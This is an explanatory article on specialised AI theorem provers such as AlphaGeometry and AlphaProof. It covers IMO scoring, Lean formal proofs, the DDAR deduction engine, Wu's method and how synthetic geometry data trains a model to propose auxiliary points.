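# Specialised, non-agentic AI systems in mathematical reasoning

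## Olympiad problems, formal proofs and the idea of a specialised prover

A specialised mathematical prover is a computer program that only searches for proofs of mathematical statements written in a fixed formal language. The two best-known recent examples are Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which works on plane geometry, and AlphaProof, which works on most other kinds of contest mathematics. Both are neurosymbolic, meaning that they combine a trained neural network with a program that manipulates symbols by exact rules. In 2024 AlphaProof and a second version of AlphaGeometry together produced the first medal-level score by any AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad. General models, the large language models behind chatbots, have since overtaken them there. Interest in specialised provers survives partly because a computer checks their proofs, and partly because a program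 that can only write proofs looks safer than a general model.

### The contest

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition for school students. Romania hosted the first in 1959, with seven countries taking part. The 2026 contest in Shanghai drew 666 contestants in 117 teams, a record according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, without calculators, and have four and a half hours to solve the three problems in each. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory (the study of whole numbers) and combinatorics (roughly, counting and arranging things).

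Each of the six problems is scored in whole numbers from 0 to 7, so the maximum is 42. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?*, partial progress can earn partial credit, but seven points require a complete and correct proof. Team leaders must agree every score with markers whom the host country brings in from around the world.

Medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) depend on how contestants score relative to one another. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, about half the contestants receive a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The Jury of team leaders sets the boundaries after the marking, and needs a two-thirds vote to give medals to more than half the contestants. Since 2015 it has voted on charts that show how many medals each option would give but hide the scores, to make self-interested voting harder. *Analysis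 of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) lists 55 gold, 105 silver and 189 bronze medals for 2026, sixteen more than half the field. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the boundaries as 29, 23 and 16 points, and three of the six British contestants finished on 22, one point short of silver.

"Gold-medal level" therefore describes a rank among one year's teenage contestants, and it can be well below full marks. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that only seven people scored 42 in 2026. A machine-checked proof either passes or fails, so in practice provers that output such proofs score in multiples of seven. Four perfect solutions earn 28 points, one short of the 29 needed for gold in both 2024 and 2026. A prover of this kind therefore needed a fifth, while a human could reach gold with one point of partial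 credit on another problem.

### Why it became a test for AI

IMO problems require a lot of ingenuity but little knowledge, and even calculus is outside the syllabus. Daniel Selsam, then at Microsoft Research, described them in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* as the hardest problems that clever people can learn to solve somewhat reliably. Each year's contest also provides hundreds of human scores to compare with an AI system's.

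The problems are also new. The regulations ask for proposals that no other competition has used, and the organisers keep the chosen problems secret until the exam. This matters a great deal for language models, which train on much of the public internet and may have seen the solutions to older problems. A lucky answer is not enough either. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, contrasts the IMO with answer-only exams, where markers need to judge only the final result.

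Selsam helped to found the IMO Grand Challenge, an effort to build an AI system that could win a gold medal at the IMO. When the 2020 contest opened, Leonardo de Moura, whose proof-checking software the team was using, told Quanta Magazine that "we'd probably get a zero". In 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets set up a $10 million fund for openly shared models that reason mathematically, and reserved $5 million of it for gold-medal performance at the IMO.

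The Grand Challenge team proposed giving the machine problems in a formal language and requiring formal proofs, to remove any ambiguity about scoring.

### Two ways to write a proof

One small theorem is that if *n* is an even whole number, then *m* × *n* is even for every whole number *m*. A proof in ordinary language might run like this.

> Suppose *n* is even. Then *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. So *mn* = *m*(*k* + *k*) = *mk* + *mk*, which is a whole number added to itself, and therefore even.

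Anyone who remembers school algebra will accept this proof, but the reader has to fill in some steps. It omits the rule that lets *m*(*k* + *k*) become *mk* + *mk*, and it doesn't show that *mk* is a whole number. These omissions are harmless in a three-line proof, but in a three-page proof an omission may hide a mistake that takes an expert some time to find.

A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader's goodwill. The textbook *Mathematics in Lean* proves the same theorem in its *Introduction* with a few lines of code:

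```lean
example : ∀ m n : Nat, Even n → Even (m * n) := by
  rintro m n ⟨k, hk⟩
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first line states the theorem: for all natural numbers *m* and *n*, if *n* is even then so is *m* × *n*. The `rintro` line takes an arbitrary *m* and *n* and unpacks the assumption that *n* is even into a number *k* and a fact, labelled `hk`, that *n* = *k* + *k*. Next, `use m * k` gives *mk* as the number whose double should equal *mn*, which leaves the goal *mn* = *mk* + *mk*. The `rw` line (for "rewrite") replaces *n* by *k* + *k*, so the goal becomes *m*(*k* + *k*) = *mk* + *mk*, which `ring` proves by the standard rules of algebra. If the proof had `use m` instead, the last goal would be *m*(*k* + *k*) = *m* + *m*. That is false in general, so `ring` would fail and the computer would immediately report an error.

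The language is Lean, which de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. It is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. The commands `rintro`, `use`, `rw` and `ring` are tactics, and each advances the proof by one step. After every tactic, Lean displays the proof state, the facts available so far and the goals that remain.

Tactics are programs, and the complicated ones have bugs. In Lean, each tactic helps to build a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. A small core program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects that term. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing except check proof terms, so a bug in a tactic cannot make the system unsound. A faulty `ring` might fail to prove something true, but it could get something false accepted only by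 producing a term that the kernel wrongly accepted. The developers keep the kernel small so that people can inspect it and write independent versions of it. The kernel cannot check whether the theorem on the first line is the one that somebody meant to prove.

The main drawback of formal proofs is their length. AxiomProver, a Lean prover from the company Axiom Math, worked through the 2025 Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates. Axiom Math's repository *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists the prover's proof of one of the twelve problems at 1,333 lines and 1,701 tactics. Such proofs are laborious for people to write, so few exist for a machine to learn from. Lean proofs are also limited to mathematics already formalised in Lean. Much of it is in a shared library, Mathlib, which in 2020 still lacked some elementary mathematics that mattered for olympiad problems.

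Ordinary language, by contrast, offers abundant text to learn from but no automatic check. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) warned that systems working in natural language can produce plausible but wrong steps. A year later the company's general model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, scored 35 out of 42 in natural language, enough for gold, and the IMO's graders found most of its solutions easy to follow. On the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one participant remarked that the Grand Challenge's assumption that the winner would use a formal proof system had turned out to be weak. A machine can therefore win gold without formal proof, but it still needs formal proof if no one will be available to grade its work.

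### One part proposes, another checks

A computer can check a proof easily, but finding one is hard because each step allows many possible next steps, so the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, identify this combinatorial explosion as the bottleneck for most symbolic provers, a line of programs going back to the Logic Theorist of the 1950s.

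Some steps are much harder to find than others. Three of the four tactics in the evenness proof are close to routine, but `use m * k` requires the prover to name an object that does not appear in the theorem, and the rules don't limit what it might name. The right choice is obvious here, but in harder proofs it can be the central idea. Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying together all the primes on any finite list, adding 1, and noting that none of the result's prime factors can be on the list. Once someone thinks of that number, the rest of the proof is short. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on the Grand Challenge team, said in 2020 that "you cannot get computers to get that idea". Five years later, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the same idea to illustrate how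 AlphaProof's environment works. The idea takes up one tactic, which defines *p* as the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1.

Modern provers use three general tools. A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then write similar text, whether in English or Lean. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. A reward signal scores the system's attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Tree search explores possible sequences of steps as a branching tree and concentrates on the branches that look promising, as a chess program does with moves.

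The specialised provers are distinctive in dividing the work between a learned part that generates candidate steps and an exact part that derives consequences or checks the steps. In AlphaGeometry, a language model generates candidate points to add to a figure, and a rule-based engine derives what follows from them. In AlphaProof, a neural network generates candidate tactics, and Lean runs them and checks the result.

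The arrangement works because the exact part will not turn a bad suggestion from the learned part into a proof, so a bad suggestion only wastes some computing time. The learned part can be wrong most of the time, provided that it is right often enough for the search to finish. In 2020 Buzzard had imagined something like this, a computer that has thousands of ideas and rejects them all until it stumbles on the right one. Automatic checking also provides a training signal, because it can mark a system's attempts at millions of problems without human help.

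None of this guarantees that a system will find a proof. At the 2024 IMO, the two DeepMind systems earned full marks on four problems and no marks on the other two, both in combinatorics.

### "Specialised" and "non-agentic"

A specialised system is built for a single domain and can take in and give out only statements in that domain. AlphaGeometry reads and writes a small formal language about points, lines and circles. It does not cover all of geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) excludes geometric inequalities, for example. AlphaProof covers much more mathematics, but it still takes in a Lean proof state and outputs a tactic. The restriction applies to the finished prover, and a general model can help to build it. AlphaProof trained on problems that a version of Gemini, a general model, had translated into Lean.

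Ju and Dong draw the boundary differently. They separate "problem-specific" from "general-purpose" systems, and put AlphaGeometry in the first group but language models trained only for mathematics in the second. They say problem-specific systems need less data and computing power but rarely transfer to another field without substantial changes.

"Non-agentic" is harder to define. People who apply it to these provers mean roughly that the program does not pursue aims in the world. It receives a statement and looks for a proof, then stops when it finds one or runs out of time. It has no access to email or a bank account, and no project that carries over from one problem to the next.

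The builders of some of these systems call them agents. Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaProof as a reinforcement-learning agent, and Axiom Math bills AxiomProver as an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover". In reinforcement learning, "agent" is a technical term for whatever chooses the actions, so a program that plays noughts and crosses can qualify. This sense is much weaker than the one that worries people about autonomous AI, but such a system still selects its steps for their expected effect on a goal. Calling a prover "non-agentic" therefore means little without specifying the system and the sense of the word.

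### Milestones

- **1959:** Herbert Gelernter presents a geometry-proving machine, in the year to which Trinh and colleagues date the study of added points and lines in automated geometry.
- **Late 1970s:** Wen-Tsun Wu publishes a method that proves geometry theorems by turning them into systems of algebraic equations.
- **January 2024:** AlphaGeometry solves 25 of a set of 30 IMO geometry problems, against ten for the previous best method.
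- **July 2024:** AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together score 28 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, one point below gold.
- **July 2025:** General models from Google DeepMind (2025) and OpenAI reach gold level with 35 points each.
- **July 2026:** AI systems from the Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei score the full 42.

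## How geometric facts are derived by rule

The rule-based part of AlphaGeometry is DDAR (short for "deductive database" and "algebraic reasoning"), a program with no neural network. DDAR starts from the facts stated in a problem and lists everything its rules and algebra can derive from them. If the goal is on the list, DDAR has a proof. On a test set of 30 IMO problems, it proved 14 without help from the language model.

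### Writing a problem down

DDAR reads statements about named points. Each statement starts with a predicate, a word for a geometric relation. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, list the nine predicates of the first AlphaGeometry:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `cong a b c d` | AB and CD are equally long |
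| `perp a b c d` | AB is perpendicular to CD |
| `para a b c d` | AB is parallel to CD |
| `coll a b c` | A, B and C lie on one line |
| `cyclic a b c d` | A, B, C and D lie on one circle |
| `eqangle a b c d e f g h` | The angle from AB to CD equals the angle from EF to GH |
| `eqratio a b c d e f g h` | The ratio of AB to CD equals that of EF to GH |
| `aconst a b c d x` | The angle between AB and CD is x |
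| `rconst a b c d y` | AB/CD = y |

The language has no separate names for lines and circles. A line is just a pair of points on it. A problem consists of a construction, a question mark and a goal. Chervonyi and colleagues use the schoolbook theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles as an example. In the language, it can be written like this:

```
triangle a b c; a b = a c ? eqangle c b c a b a b c
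```

The goal is that the angle from CB to CA equals the angle from BA to BC.

These are directed angles, which measure the turn from one line to another, always in the same rotational sense. A turn of 180 degrees counts as zero because it brings a line back onto itself. One statement about directed angles often covers several differently shaped figures that a human solver would have to treat as separate cases. But with directed angles, the language cannot specify which of the two angles formed by crossing lines is meant. It also has no predicate for a point lying inside a triangle or between two other points. DDAR partly compensates by drawing the figure with numerical coordinates and using the drawing to check a few side conditions, such as whether three points are not on the same line, or whether two triangles have their corners in the same clockwise order.

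### Matching rules until nothing new appears

The deductive database is a list of if-then rules, an approach that Chou, Gao and Zhang published in 2000. Each rule has the form "if P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₖ, then Q", where every P and the Q are statements in the geometric language. Logicians call such rules Horn clauses. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Newclid*, took AlphaGeometry's 16,000 lines of code apart, rebuilt the engine and printed its rules in readable form. Two of them are:

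```
cyclic A B P Q => eqangle P A P B Q A Q B
eqangle P A P B Q A Q B, ncoll P Q A B => cyclic A B P Q
```

The upper rule is the inscribed angle theorem: if four points lie on a circle, the segment between two of them subtends equal angles at the other two. The lower rule is its converse, with the side condition `ncoll` to exclude points that all lie on one line.

DDAR's rules are theorems rather than axioms. Bordg (2026), in *The Topological Dual of a Dataset*, describes them as shortcuts that AlphaGeometry's programmers wrote by hand and that the system never derives or verifies. An engine that started from Euclid's axioms would need a long chain of steps to reach the inscribed angle theorem, but DDAR has it built in as a rule. Users therefore have to trust the list of rules and the code that applies them. Bordg points out that nobody has formally proved the engine sound.

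To apply a rule, the engine looks for points in the figure that make all the rule's conditions true, and adds the conclusion to its collection of facts. The new fact may satisfy a condition of another rule, so the engine goes through the rules again. It stops when a full pass adds nothing. The resulting collection is the deduction closure of the original facts. The process must end because a figure with finitely many points has only finitely many facts of these kinds.

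Suppose that a problem gives four points with AB perpendicular to BC and AD perpendicular to DC, and asks for a proof that angle BAC equals angle BDC. The proof has three steps:

1. The angles at B and D are both 90 degrees, so they are equal: `eqangle b a b c d a d c`.
2. B and D therefore see the segment AC at the same angle. The converse rule applies and adds `cyclic a c b d`.
3. All four points now lie on one circle, so the inscribed angle theorem applies to every segment between two of them. For BC it gives `eqangle a b a c d b d c`, which is the goal.

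The engine derives facts without using the goal as a guide, so it would also derive that angle ABD equals angle ACD, along with every other consequence its rules can reach. To turn these facts into a proof, DDAR records which earlier facts produced each new one. It then works backwards from the goal and discards everything the goal did not depend on, a procedure called traceback. In Trinh and colleagues' translation of a 2004 IMO problem, traceback showed that the proof never used the condition that a certain point was a midpoint. The theorem therefore held more generally than stated, which the translators had missed.

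### Angles and ratios as linear equations

Step 1 of the proof above is a kind of arithmetic that is very common in olympiad proofs. Contestants call it angle chasing, which means adding and subtracting known angles to find the one they want. If-then rules handle this badly because each pattern of additions would need its own rule. The algebraic half of DDAR handles all the patterns at once.

It assigns each line a number *d*, the angle between that line and the horizontal, counted modulo 180 degrees. Parallel lines have equal values of *d*, and perpendicular lines have values that differ by 90. An equality between two angles becomes an equation such as *d*₁ − *d*₂ = *d*₃ − *d*₄. Now suppose that line 1 is perpendicular to line 2, and line 2 to line 3:

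- *d*₁ − *d*₂ = 90
- *d*₂ − *d*₃ = 90

Adding the equations removes *d*₂ and leaves *d*₁ − *d*₃ = 180. Since 180 is 0 modulo 180, lines 1 and 3 have the same direction, so they are parallel.

A real figure may give dozens of equations in dozens of unknowns. DDAR writes the coefficients into a matrix, with a row for each equation and a column for each unknown, and applies Gaussian elimination, which adds multiples of rows to one another until every unknown is expressed through as few others as possible. Trinh and colleagues give an example that includes the equations *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, neither of which contains both *b* and *d*. Moving everything to one side gives *a* − 2*b* + *c* = 0 and −*a* − *c* + 2*d* = 0, and adding these gives 2*d* − 2*b* = 0. If the unknowns are lengths, it follows that *b* = *d*. If they are directions modulo 180°, halving the equation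 leaves a second possibility, that the two lines are perpendicular, and something outside the equations has to exclude it. After the elimination, the engine searches the result for every relation that the predicates can express, such as two equal unknowns or two equal differences.

Taking logarithms turns an equation between ratios, such as AB/CD = EF/GH, into a linear one, log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The engine therefore keeps a separate table of equations in the logarithms of lengths, and the first AlphaGeometry had another for plain distances along a line.

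Each table makes one kind of relation linear, and relations that fit none of the tables are out of reach. For example, the first AlphaGeometry could not use Pythagoras's theorem, because the theorem adds squares of lengths, which is linear neither in the lengths nor in their logarithms. Sicca and colleagues remark that no human contestant at IMO level would have this gap, and they added the theorem to Newclid through specially written predicates. The Harmonic Team (2025), in *Aristotle*, found a neater remedy for Yuclid, the geometry engine of the company's prover, by giving it a table for squared lengths. Perpendicularity also becomes a linear equation in this table: AB is perpendicular to CD exactly when AC² + BD² = AD² + BC².

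Traceback works for algebra too, although it is harder there, since a derived equation may combine many rows. The engine looks for the combination that uses the fewest. If *A* is the matrix of known equations and *t* the list of coefficients in the derived one, it chooses non-negative whole-number vectors *x* and *y* that minimise the sum of all *x*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ, subject to

*A*ᵀ(*x* − *y*) = *t*.

The rows with a non-zero value of *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ are the ones that the proof cites.

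The rules and the algebra take turns. If a rule derives that two lines are parallel, that adds an equation to the algebra. If the algebra derives that two angles are equal, that may let a rule identify a new circle. Trinh and colleagues found that the rules alone solved 7 of their 30 problems, while the rules and algebra together solved 14.

### What changed in AlphaGeometry 2

The engine can only attempt problems that its language can express. By Chervonyi and colleagues' count, the nine original predicates covered 66% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and AlphaGeometry 2 raised the figure to 88%. Trinh and colleagues had reported 75% for the original predicates, but they excluded combinatorial geometry.

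The simpler additions include two predicates for problems where the size of an angle or ratio has to be found rather than proved equal to a given value. Three more express linear equations with any number of terms, which are needed for problems such as the one from 2024, where two angles have to add up to 180 degrees.

Problems about moving points required a new kind of statement. A typical problem asks for a proof that a point A always stays on some fixed line as another point, X, moves around a circle. The original AlphaGeometry language couldn't express this because the problem doesn't name any fixed points on that line. AlphaGeometry 2 uses an asterisk for an unnamed fixed point, so `? coll a * * : X` means that A stays on a fixed line while X moves. It has eleven statement types of this kind.

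The new language also accepts points that must satisfy three or more conditions at once. The old language defined each point by at most two conditions, as the intersection of two lines or circles. A triangle whose incentre I (the centre of its inscribed circle) satisfies IA = 2·IB exceeds that limit, and a program cannot draw it just by placing one point after another.

In AlphaGeometry 2, Chervonyi and colleagues also changed the engine to allow two names for the same point. The first DDAR required points with different names to be different, which ruled out a common olympiad technique. Suppose that lines *a* and *b* meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a circle *ω*. Since a direct proof may be hard to find, a contestant might instead define X′ as a point where *a* meets *ω* and prove that X′ lies on *b*. Both X and X′ then lie on *a* and *b*, and two different lines meet at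 most once, so X and X′ are the same point and X is on the circle. This is often easier because X′ is on the circle by definition, so the inscribed angle theorem is available from the start. The new engine merges the two points once it has proved them equal. Other teams have made similar changes. *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives its engine an explicit rule that two points lying on the same two lines are identical.

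The largest change was in speed. Matching is slow because the engine has to try rules on many combinations of points. In the first version, the worst-case time to search for similar triangles grew with the eighth power of the number of points, so doubling the points could multiply the work by 256. AlphaGeometry 2 instead goes through all triples of points once and computes a code, called a hash, from the shape of each triangle. Two triangles with the same hash are similar. To find circles, the engine stores a hash of the segment AB together with the angle AXB, for each point X and segment AB. If two points give the same hash, the segment makes the same angle at both, so they lie on one circle with A and B. The engine computes the hashes from the algebra, not from measurements of the drawing, so a match means that the equality follows from known facts.

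This change and a rewrite of the elimination step in C++, a faster language, cut the average run time on Chervonyi and colleagues' benchmark from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. The benchmark was 25 IMO problems that DDAR cannot solve alone, so each run continued to the full closure. The times are probably totals for all 25 problems, which would put the old engine at about 47 seconds per problem. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the same engine at 42.77 seconds per problem on a similar set, and their own at 1.75. Yuclid takes about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core once it has the drawing.

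### Wu's method, the algebraic alternative

DDAR uses algebra only for equations that it can make linear. Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, uses algebra for the entire problem. It gives every point coordinates and writes each condition as a polynomial that must equal zero. To test whether the conclusion follows, it divides the conclusion's polynomial by those of the conditions, one after another. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem is true, except perhaps in degenerate cases that the method lists as it goes, such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line.

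Take the theorem that the midpoint of a right triangle's longest side is equally far from all three corners. Put the right angle at B = (0, 0), with A = (*a*, 0) and C = (0, *c*), and let M = (*x*, *y*) be the midpoint of AC. The midpoint condition says that 2*x* − *a* = 0 and 2*y* − *c* = 0. One part of the conclusion is that MA² = MB², or

(*x* − *a*)² + *y*² − *x*² − *y*² = 0.

The left side simplifies to *a*² − 2*ax*, or −*a*(2*x* − *a*). Dividing this by the condition 2*x* − *a* leaves no remainder, so MA = MB. M is the midpoint of A and C, so MA = MC, which completes the proof. DDAR includes this theorem in its list of rules, while Wu's method doesn't need such a list.

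In principle, Wu's method can decide any problem whose conditions and conclusion are all polynomial equations, a guarantee DDAR lacks. In practice, the polynomials can grow enormous. Trinh and colleagues allowed the method 48 hours per problem and reported that it solved 10 of their 30 problems, although it solved 75% of a broader set of 231 that included textbook exercises.

In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and solved 15 of the 30 problems. They could translate only 26 of the problems for their software. The method solved 14 within five seconds and one in three minutes. On the other 11, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes. Both teams used the geometry program JGEX, so the gap between 10 and 15 probably reflects how they translated the problems.

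Wu's method and DDAR overlap little in the problems they solve. DDAR alone solves 14 and Wu's method alone solves 15, but running the two side by side solved 21, so they have only 8 in common. Two of Wu's 15 were among the five that the complete AlphaGeometry, including its language model, had failed on, so adding Wu's method raised AlphaGeometry's score from 25 to 27. Wu's method looks like a good choice for anyone who only wants to know whether a geometry theorem is true.

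Wu's method produces a long polynomial calculation that gives a reader little idea why the theorem holds. Trinh and colleagues set the method aside partly for this reason, and partly because they wanted an approach that might work in other parts of mathematics. Sinha and colleagues argue that unreadable proofs are not a sufficient reason to dismiss it.

### How far the engine gets alone

Researchers use two main test sets for olympiad geometry. IMO-AG-30 contains the 30 problems from 2000 to 2022 that Trinh and colleagues selected because the first AlphaGeometry's language could express them. IMO-AG-50 contains all 45 geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, rewritten as 50 formal problems, including those that no version of the language can express. The table shows how many problems each engine solves without any points added to the figure. HAGeo is Duan and colleagues' system. TongGeometry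 is another neurosymbolic prover, and its score comes from Chervonyi and colleagues' comparison.

| Engine | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-AG-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive database without algebra | 7 | – |
| AlphaGeometry's DDAR | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry 2's DDAR | 15 | 16 |
| HAGeo's DDAR | 15 | – |
| Yuclid | 17 | – |
| TongGeometry's engine | 18 | – |

AlphaGeometry 2's engine is more than 300 times as fast as its predecessor but solves only two more problems out of 50. More speed cannot help much here, because the old engine had already derived every fact it could on the problems it failed, and the goal was not among those facts.

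Adding rules helps somewhat, but it is hard to predict which ones will help. Sicca and colleagues added six well-known theorems to Newclid, including Pappus's theorem and Simson's line theorem. Some proofs became shorter, but Newclid solved no additional problems in IMO-AG-30. More basic rules, which nobody had noticed were missing, helped more. Problem 1 of the 2008 IMO is to prove that six points lie on one circle. Sicca and colleagues worked out four useful extra points by hand and gave them to the original DDAR, which still failed. It lacked two elementary facts about the centre of a circle, including that the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. With those rules added and the same four points, Newclid found a proof. Yuclid can also use the law of sines, which lets it solve one more problem but makes it about ten times slower, so its developers recommend leaving that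 rule switched off.

The main obstacle is that every rule in the database draws a conclusion about points already in the figure, and none adds a new one. Many olympiad proofs depend on an auxiliary construction, an extra point or line that the problem never mentions. Trinh and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the isosceles triangle from the start of this section, assuming for simplicity that the engine has no rule for isosceles triangles. With only A, B and C, such an engine cannot prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Once someone adds the midpoint D of BC, the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and their angles at B and C are equal. DDAR could check that proof almost instantly, but it cannot add D.

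Even with the right points added, other limits remain. Six of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50 are beyond AlphaGeometry 2's language because they involve inequalities or a variable number of points. The language names each point separately, so it cannot express a statement about *n* points for every whole number *n*. It also doesn't cover solid geometry or non-linear equations.

Two further problems, the sixth of 2018 and the sixth of 2023, can be expressed in AlphaGeometry 2's language, but the full system failed to solve them. Chervonyi and colleagues attribute this to techniques that DDAR lacks, including inversion and projective geometry. Inversion is a transformation that swaps the inside and outside of a circle and can turn other circles into straight lines. Projective geometry studies the properties that survive when a figure is viewed from a different angle. The lack of these techniques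 is a less absolute barrier than a gap in the language, since both problems should in theory have proofs without them, but those proofs would be longer and need more extra points.

Some limits have turned out to be less strict than they seemed. Sicca and colleagues argued that two problems in IMO-AG-30 were undecidable for engines of this design. One of them, Problem 3 of 2021, places a point inside a triangle, a condition that cannot be expressed in the engine's language. They claimed that the theorem is false if the point lies outside, so any proof in the language would also cover a false case. But Sinha and colleagues had already reported a proof by Wu's method, whose equations cannot express "inside" either. The other, Problem 6 of 2008, concerns two circles with four common tangents. The tangents meet in six places, only one of which makes the theorem true, and no predicate distinguishes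 it from the others. Duan and colleagues have since published a proof that their own engine produced using two extra points, and the complete AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 problems in the set. In the 2008 problem, the numerical drawing probably supplies the information missing from the predicates, since it shows the right pair of tangents and the engine takes its side conditions from the drawing.

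## How a language model learns to propose new points

In the isosceles triangle, the proof needs three pairs of equal sides, but the problem gives only one, AB = AC. Adding the midpoint D of BC gives the other two, BD = CD and the shared side AD.

Auxiliary constructions like D play the same role in geometry as the `use m * k` step in the evenness proof, and there are infinitely many of them. The point where the bisector of angle A meets BC would work as well as D, but adding only the midpoint of AB would give the engine a few more true facts without leading to a proof. In a figure with 12 points, a solver could add any of 66 midpoints, or the centre of any of up to 220 circles through three of the points, and each added point increases the number of options for the next.

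Earlier programs relied on hand-written recipes. Trinh and colleagues mention a set of 18 by Chou and colleagues. One of them applies when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, and extends AO beyond O to a new point C with OC = OA. A list like this contains only the tricks that its programmers thought of and could put into code. (Others choose points partly at random, as Duan and colleagues do in HAGeo.)

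Trinh and colleagues trained a language model to propose new points. Hardly any olympiad geometry proofs exist in a formal language, so the team wrote a program to generate artificial training examples, known as synthetic data.

### Making examples from random figures

The program draws a figure and then looks for theorems in it. It adds one object at a time from a fixed list of constructions, such as a midpoint, an incentre or a point at a given angle, because conditions chosen all at once might contradict one another. Suppose it has drawn a triangle ABC and a point H, with BH perpendicular to AC and CH perpendicular to AB. It then happens to add D, where line BH meets AC, and E, where line CH meets AB.

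DDAR computes the deduction closure of this figure. One of the facts in it is that AH is perpendicular to BC, which is the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point. Traceback from that fact recovers a proof:

1. Angles BDC and BEC are right angles, so B, C, D and E lie on one circle.
2. Angles ADH and AEH are right angles, so A, D, H and E lie on one circle.
3. By the inscribed angle theorem, the circle ADHE makes the angle from AH to AC equal to the angle from EC to ED. The circle BCDE makes the angle from EC to ED equal to the angle from BC to BH.
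4. The angle from AH to AC therefore equals the angle from BC to BH. Since AC is perpendicular to BH, AH is perpendicular to BC.

The proof uses all six points, but the statement mentions only A, B, C and H, which can be drawn without D or E. So the program moves D and E from the problem to the start of the proof. Trinh and colleagues call these moved points the "dependency difference" between the conclusion and the objects it mentions. D and E were already in the construction, but the finished example reads as if someone had looked at four points and thought of adding two more. The program never has to solve a hard problem, because it makes its problems out of solutions it already has.

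Most facts in a closure give less interesting examples. For example, it is also a theorem that B, C, D and E lie on one circle, but D and E are part of its statement, so its proof has no auxiliary points.

Traceback finds one proof of each fact, and that proof may use points it doesn't need, so a further step removes them. The first AlphaGeometry tried discarding every possible subset of the auxiliary points and reran DDAR on what was left, so the number of runs doubled with each extra point. AlphaGeometry 2 tries removing each point once, starting with those that no other point depends on, and leaves it out if DDAR can still prove the goal. For ten points, this takes ten runs instead of up to 1,024. Chervonyi and colleagues explain that the resulting set may not be the smallest possible, but none of its points can be removed.

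Trinh and colleagues ran the first version of the program on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. It sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises and produced about 500 million proofs, 100 million of them distinct. Only 9% contained an auxiliary construction. The longest proof ran to 247 steps, but only about 0.05% were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the olympiad test problems. Most of the theorems lacked the symmetry that human problem-setters like. Nearly 20 also appear in a published collection of 231 mostly easier problems, but none appear in IMO-AG-30. Because AlphaGeometry's model trained only on these proofs, this is good evidence that AlphaGeometry did not memorise its olympiad solutions.

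For AlphaGeometry 2, Chervonyi and colleagues generated about 300 million theorems from random figures up to twice as large as those used for the first AlphaGeometry, with proofs up to ten times as long. They also raised the share of examples with auxiliary points from 9% to 50%.

The new data includes theorems about moving points. As it draws a figure, the program records which points control the movement of others. Suppose DDAR proves that A, B and C lie on one line, and moving a point X moves C but not A or B. The program then has a theorem that C stays on a fixed line as X moves. The theorem doesn't mention A or B, so they become auxiliary points, and anyone proving it has to find two fixed points that determine the line.

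### Learning from the examples

Each training example is a string of text with the premises first, then the conclusion, then the proof. The model learns to predict the next symbol. Since the auxiliary points stand at the start of the proof, a model that has read a new problem and begins to write a proof will often begin with a new point. In AlphaGeometry 2's notation, the midpoint in the isosceles triangle would look roughly like this:

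```
x00 d : coll b c d (00) cong d b d c (01)
```

The marker `x00` introduces an auxiliary point. The rest defines D as a point on line BC with DB = DC and numbers the two facts so that later steps can refer to them.

Only 9% of the first model's training examples contained auxiliary points, so it would have spent most of its training on deductions that DDAR makes anyway. Trinh and colleagues therefore trained it in two phases, first on all 100 million examples and then on the 9 million with auxiliary points. Without the second phase, the number of IMO-AG-30 problems solved fell from 25 to 23. Without the first, it fell to 21, which is more surprising because that phase consists mostly of plain deduction. Trinh and colleagues' explanation is that a point is useful only if the engine can do something with it, and a model can learn from the engine's proofs what the engine can do. Half of AlphaGeometry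 2's training examples contain auxiliary points, so it needs only one phase.

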